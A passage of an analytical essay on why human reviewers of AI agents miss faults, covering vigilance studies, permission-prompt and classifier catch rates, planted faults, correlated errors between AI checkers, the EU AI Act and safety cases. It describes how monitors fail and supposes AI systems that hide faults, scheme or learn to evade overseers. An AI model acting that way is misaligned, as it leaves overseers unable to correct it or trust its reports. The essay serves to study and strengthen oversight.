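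Lower effort can't fully explain that. If a person working alone finds 60% of failures, and each partner in a pair makes less effort and finds 45%, the pair would still find about 70% as long as their misses were independent. Either the partners overlooked many of the same failures or the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

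It also matters whether the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict. In a second experiment by Cymek, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be right for three-quarters of the session and then disappear. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9) but found about as many of the unmarked letters. In earlier experiments with chemical products, where people also had other tasks, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less and found fewer defects. In both settings, pairs still did better than individuals.

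Most approval systems show the second person that the first has already approved, and increasingly the first checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot was right for three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while students checking after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time, so a log of what they looked at would not have shown the difference.

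Extra checkers might even make oversight worse. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure, because one error can disable several safeguards at once, guards may leave the work to each other, and organisations take more risks when they feel protected. A company might similarly give an AI agent more freedom because two people sign off its work. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of the three effects. But Bunn points out in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these arguments only show that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards may still bring a substantial benefit.

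### Fifteen reviewers or one classifier

Anthropic's test of permission prompts shows how expensive it would be to make up for inattention with more people. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the company's classifier blocked 89.0%. If testers' misses were independent, n of them looking at each command would catch

1 − 0.864ⁿ

It would take fifteen reviewers to reach 88.8%. Testers who had answered 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of the commands, and at that rate it would take 43 reviewers. If each reviewer also wrongly refused 2% of harmless commands, about 26% of harmless commands would be refused by at least one of the fifteen.

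Adding a person to the classifier also helps very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the classifier and testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Commands that look harmless to a classifier probably look harmless to people too, so a person who checks after a good classifier is left with the harder cases.

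How a company combines the two checks matters much more than whether it has both. The 89.6% assumes that either check can stop a command. If both had to object, the pair would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. A company that lets a person dismiss an AI's alerts is closer to the second arrangement. The 13% is a worst case, because the testers didn't know that the classifier had objected, and people probably look harder at a command that comes with a warning. Anthropic's own design hands some decisions back to the user. After a block, Claude may ask for permission directly, and if it is still stuck after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

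Improving reviewers' attention looks cheaper than hiring more reviewers. In the experiment with the file of raw invoices, volunteers who saw the best prompts refused 76% of unsafe requests. If two such people made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would refuse 94% of unsafe requests. However, the volunteers had an easier job than a programmer in the middle of a project.

### Planted faults

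An organisation can also hide known faults among the real work to keep reviewers alert and to measure how many they catch. Airports already do this with X-ray systems that insert fake threats into images of real luggage.

Laboratory evidence suggests that planting faults changes people's threshold for reporting a fault more reliably than it improves their judgement. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, nor did having them search in pairs. Chen and Howe report that Wolfe and colleagues inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with a target, into 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2%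 of them with a target. People then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and d′, which measures how well people tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. Two later studies, with airport screeners and with specialists who look for signs of cervical cancer, did find an increase in d′.

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading at the same workload. In double reading, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. With planted targets, one person searched each image, and the time saved went on extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People with planted targets took longer to decide that an image was clear (22.8 seconds against 13.5). They found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the two experiments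 produced no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

That is less discouraging for AI oversight than it sounds. A single reviewer checking work that contained planted faults did about as well as a pair, and a lower threshold for flagging faults is useful wherever missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm.

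Planted faults help mainly with faults of the same kind. In one experiment that Chen and Howe describe, showing people a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting obviously destructive commands would probably not teach a programmer to notice confidential data in an ordinary-looking file. People also cannot plant kinds of faults that nobody has thought of, and a deceptive system would be most likely to produce those.

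*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which feedback on every case made people miss more rare targets, apparently because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. When people got feedback only during bursts in which targets were common, they missed fewer, because people judge how common targets are from the cases they hear about. A company should therefore probably tell reviewers about the planted faults they missed, but not keep confirming that sound work was sound.

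Planting flaws has fewer drawbacks when it is used for measurement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies seed flaws in their own agents' activity and publish the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. It also proposes that they report the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix. One of its estimates is that people review between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the 50 to 100 million transcripts produced each week, or about 50 transcripts.

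Measuring an individual reviewer takes time. If a reviewer catches about half of 100 planted faults, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and at one planted fault a week, reaching 100 takes about two years. A company can get an average for its reviewers much sooner by pooling their results. Planted faults can also catch reviewers who sign without reading. A signature on a planted fault proves that the check failed, though it doesn't establish whether the reviewer was dishonest or missed the fault.

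*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests giving reviewers a break, a change of task or retraining when they miss a test fault. It also suggests watching for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could turn against their staff, and that people learn to satisfy any measure they know about. For example, a reviewer could pause for 30 seconds before every click to appear careful.

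### Fewer decisions and fresher people

If a person decides only the cases that need human judgment, the share of faults stopped is the share that reaches the person multiplied by the person's hit rate. In the earlier example, 200 unusual actions included 80 of the 100 harmful ones, so two in every five actions would be harmful if a person reviewed only those 200. Faults would no longer be rare, and the person would have time to look at each case properly, but nobody would review the other 20 harmful actions.

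Results therefore depend heavily on how well the system picks the cases for people to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks. This is probably because the second system gave better signals about which of its outputs were doubtful. An agent that hid its faults would send misleading signals, so a company worried about deception can't let the agent choose what people review.

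There is much less evidence for rest, rotation and practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, sharing long watches, regular work without AI, and keeping approvers separate from anyone who benefits from approval. They compiled these ideas from other fields and did not test them on people who oversee agents.

Breaks seem sensible given that Mackworth's watchers lost accuracy, though Cymek's results are a partial exception. Over a session of about an hour, people sped up from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds per image but did not find significantly fewer letters. Changing the person on watch also takes time. If each newcomer needs as long to get a feel for the process as Bainbridge's operators did, half-hour turns could require nearly as much time for handovers as for watching.

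Practice without AI maintains reviewers' existing skills, which should help them catch errors a competent person would recognise. It can't help much where the system already outperforms the best people.

### AI that checks AI

The classifier's lead over the testers suggests that software that looks for faults has the best results of any remedy so far. Developers can also improve it quickly. When the safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

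However, researchers wrote the dangerous commands in the 1,053-tester experiment, so the 89% doesn't measure how often the classifier would catch a harmful action that Claude had proposed for reasons that seemed good to Claude. The classifier and the agent come from the same developer, and the classifier won't catch a mistake that both make.

Several studies suggest that such shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They did so more often when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and any good model might choose them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that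 more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI checkers will share the most mistakes with the systems they check just when people can no longer check those systems themselves.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts a number on the overlap for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

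n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.3. For people, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters and a large crowd is worth 5. The human figures come from other research, and forecasting is a different task from finding faults, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a mediocre human reviewer can add more to an AI checker than a second AI checker would, provided that the person's mistakes really are different.

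In Anthropic's test, the testers and the classifier overlapped too much, perhaps because both were judging a line of text. People may overlap less with AI checkers when they look at something else. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines failures that went unnoticed at first in one working AI agent system. The system ran 4,286 tests and 827 other checks, and nearly all of them passed during most of the incidents. A person who looked at the product as a user would found more of the failures than any other method did. The sample includes only failures that the tests had missed, so the tests were bound to look bad, but the person's success is still informative. The developers also set up an AI "observer" to criticise the previous day's output, and it found real problems, among them a fabrication and two bugs in the observer itself.

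A capable AI checker may also lead people to look less closely, as the robot apparently did, and asking them to decide first only partly solves the problem.

### What the law can ask of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for some systems.

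In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that the Act's provision on automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the provider has to make people aware of the bias, when it occurs in the organisation that uses the system and controls the workload and the training. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer gave in to the bias would require a court to know what the overseer would have decided without it, and often nobody knows that. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research, and that both providers and users be accountable.

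Awareness is also a weak remedy, since Skitka's students still followed over 40% of the wrong prompts after being taught about automation bias. A provider could meet the duty with a good training module and still leave overseers accepting about as many of the system's errors as before. A rule requiring organisations to measure what share of planted faults their overseers catch would deal with both difficulties, since the right answer to a planted fault is known in advance.

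The EDPS asks for more than awareness. Its 2025 paper calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions, and effective when it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It also recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. Under that presumption, the police would have had to ask whether the tool was good enough to use with nobody checking it, and could not have cited the officers' involvement as a safeguard.

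In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to show that its form of human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

That seems right for any rule whose purpose is to catch errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what it calls "fictional human oversight". It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to make an independent judgement, and checking afterwards whether they were able to change outcomes. But a law may also require a person for reasons that evidence about hit rates doesn't address, such as giving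 someone who has lost a benefit a human to appeal to.

### Safety cases that rest on oversight

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, because it lacked the necessary situational awareness or stealth. DeepMind set the bar for stealth at the level of the best humans, on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so.

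Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report finding no threat modelling, case studies or data to support the premise about oversight. They also give two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

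The CrowdStrike example is enough to refute "cannot". Knight Capital's loss was below $1 billion, the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that someone who meant harm could have got past the same controls, though a deliberate fault that looked like an ordinary mistake would presumably pass just as easily. Neither DeepMind nor the reviewers say how many dangerous changes ordinary oversight stops for each one it lets through.

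A safety case needs the rate at which overseers miss faults, because the risk that remains is the original risk multiplied by that rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent would attempt ten catastrophic actions a year and overseers stop 90% of them. One a year would still get through. To claim less than one in a thousand years, the developer would need other safeguards that cut the risk by a further factor of more than 1,000.

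Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of human error. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk analysts, starts with a rate of one error in 1,000 for a simple action such as pressing a button. Analysts then adjust the rate for stress, available time, training and other conditions. Whaley and colleagues advise against using a figure below one in 100,000 for a single human error, because at that level even the chance that the operator has a heart attack becomes significant.

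The method also covers checkers who depend on each other. When colleagues check an action side by side, analysts must treat the third error as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones, and the fourth as highly dependent, unless they document a reason not to. In the older method that these levels come from, moderate dependence raises an error rate of 1% to about 15%, and high dependence to about 50%. By those figures, a third or fourth signature on an AI agent's work adds very little protection if the signers sit together and trust each other.

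Good practice in high-hazard industries is less strict. Watson and Sides observe in *Check Mate* that companies there may formally claim two-person checks in their safety cases, although evidence for such checks is lacking. An AI developer that wanted to claim credit for oversight could do better by reporting how often its human and AI checkers catch planted faults under normal workloads, and how often both miss the same ones.

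### Reliable institutions with fallible members

Many airlines and power companies go for decades without a disaster even though their employees overlook things. This makes the third premise of the case against human overseers look too pessimistic.

Combining many unreliable answers can produce a reliable one if their errors are independent. In computer science, if a randomized program answers a yes-or-no question correctly two times in three, the majority answer from 101 runs will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The program's errors are independent because it makes fresh random choices on each run. People's errors are not independent, so an institution has to create that independence by giving people different things to look at.

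Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects single scans as they arrive, a developer watches the system's performance over weeks, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patients' reports. A fault that looks normal on any single scan may be obvious when someone reviews a thousand of them. Whaley and colleagues likewise explain that a chain of dependent errors breaks when operators receive information, from any source, that corrects their understanding of the situation.

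If each look has an independent 13.6% chance of success, one inattentive reviewer who meets the same fault fifteen times has about an 89% chance of noticing it at least once, the same as fifteen such reviewers who each look once. An organisation can therefore tolerate poor reviewers when faults recur, do little harm each time, and leave traces that somebody can act on later. Much ordinary software work is like this, since a bad change usually stays in the records and somebody can reverse it.

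The third premise is probably false for faults of that kind. It is much harder to dismiss for a single irreversible action, because reviewers get only one chance to catch it. Organisations that handle such actions well often make them impossible, or at least awkward, instead of relying on someone to notice. For example, Anthropic's classifier is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

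The reply also assumes that the faults don't adapt to the institution. Airlines became safe partly by investigating accidents, and autopilots don't learn from those investigations how to hide their faults. An AI system trained on its overseers' reactions might learn to hide its faults, and then months without a recorded problem would be no evidence that the layers were working.
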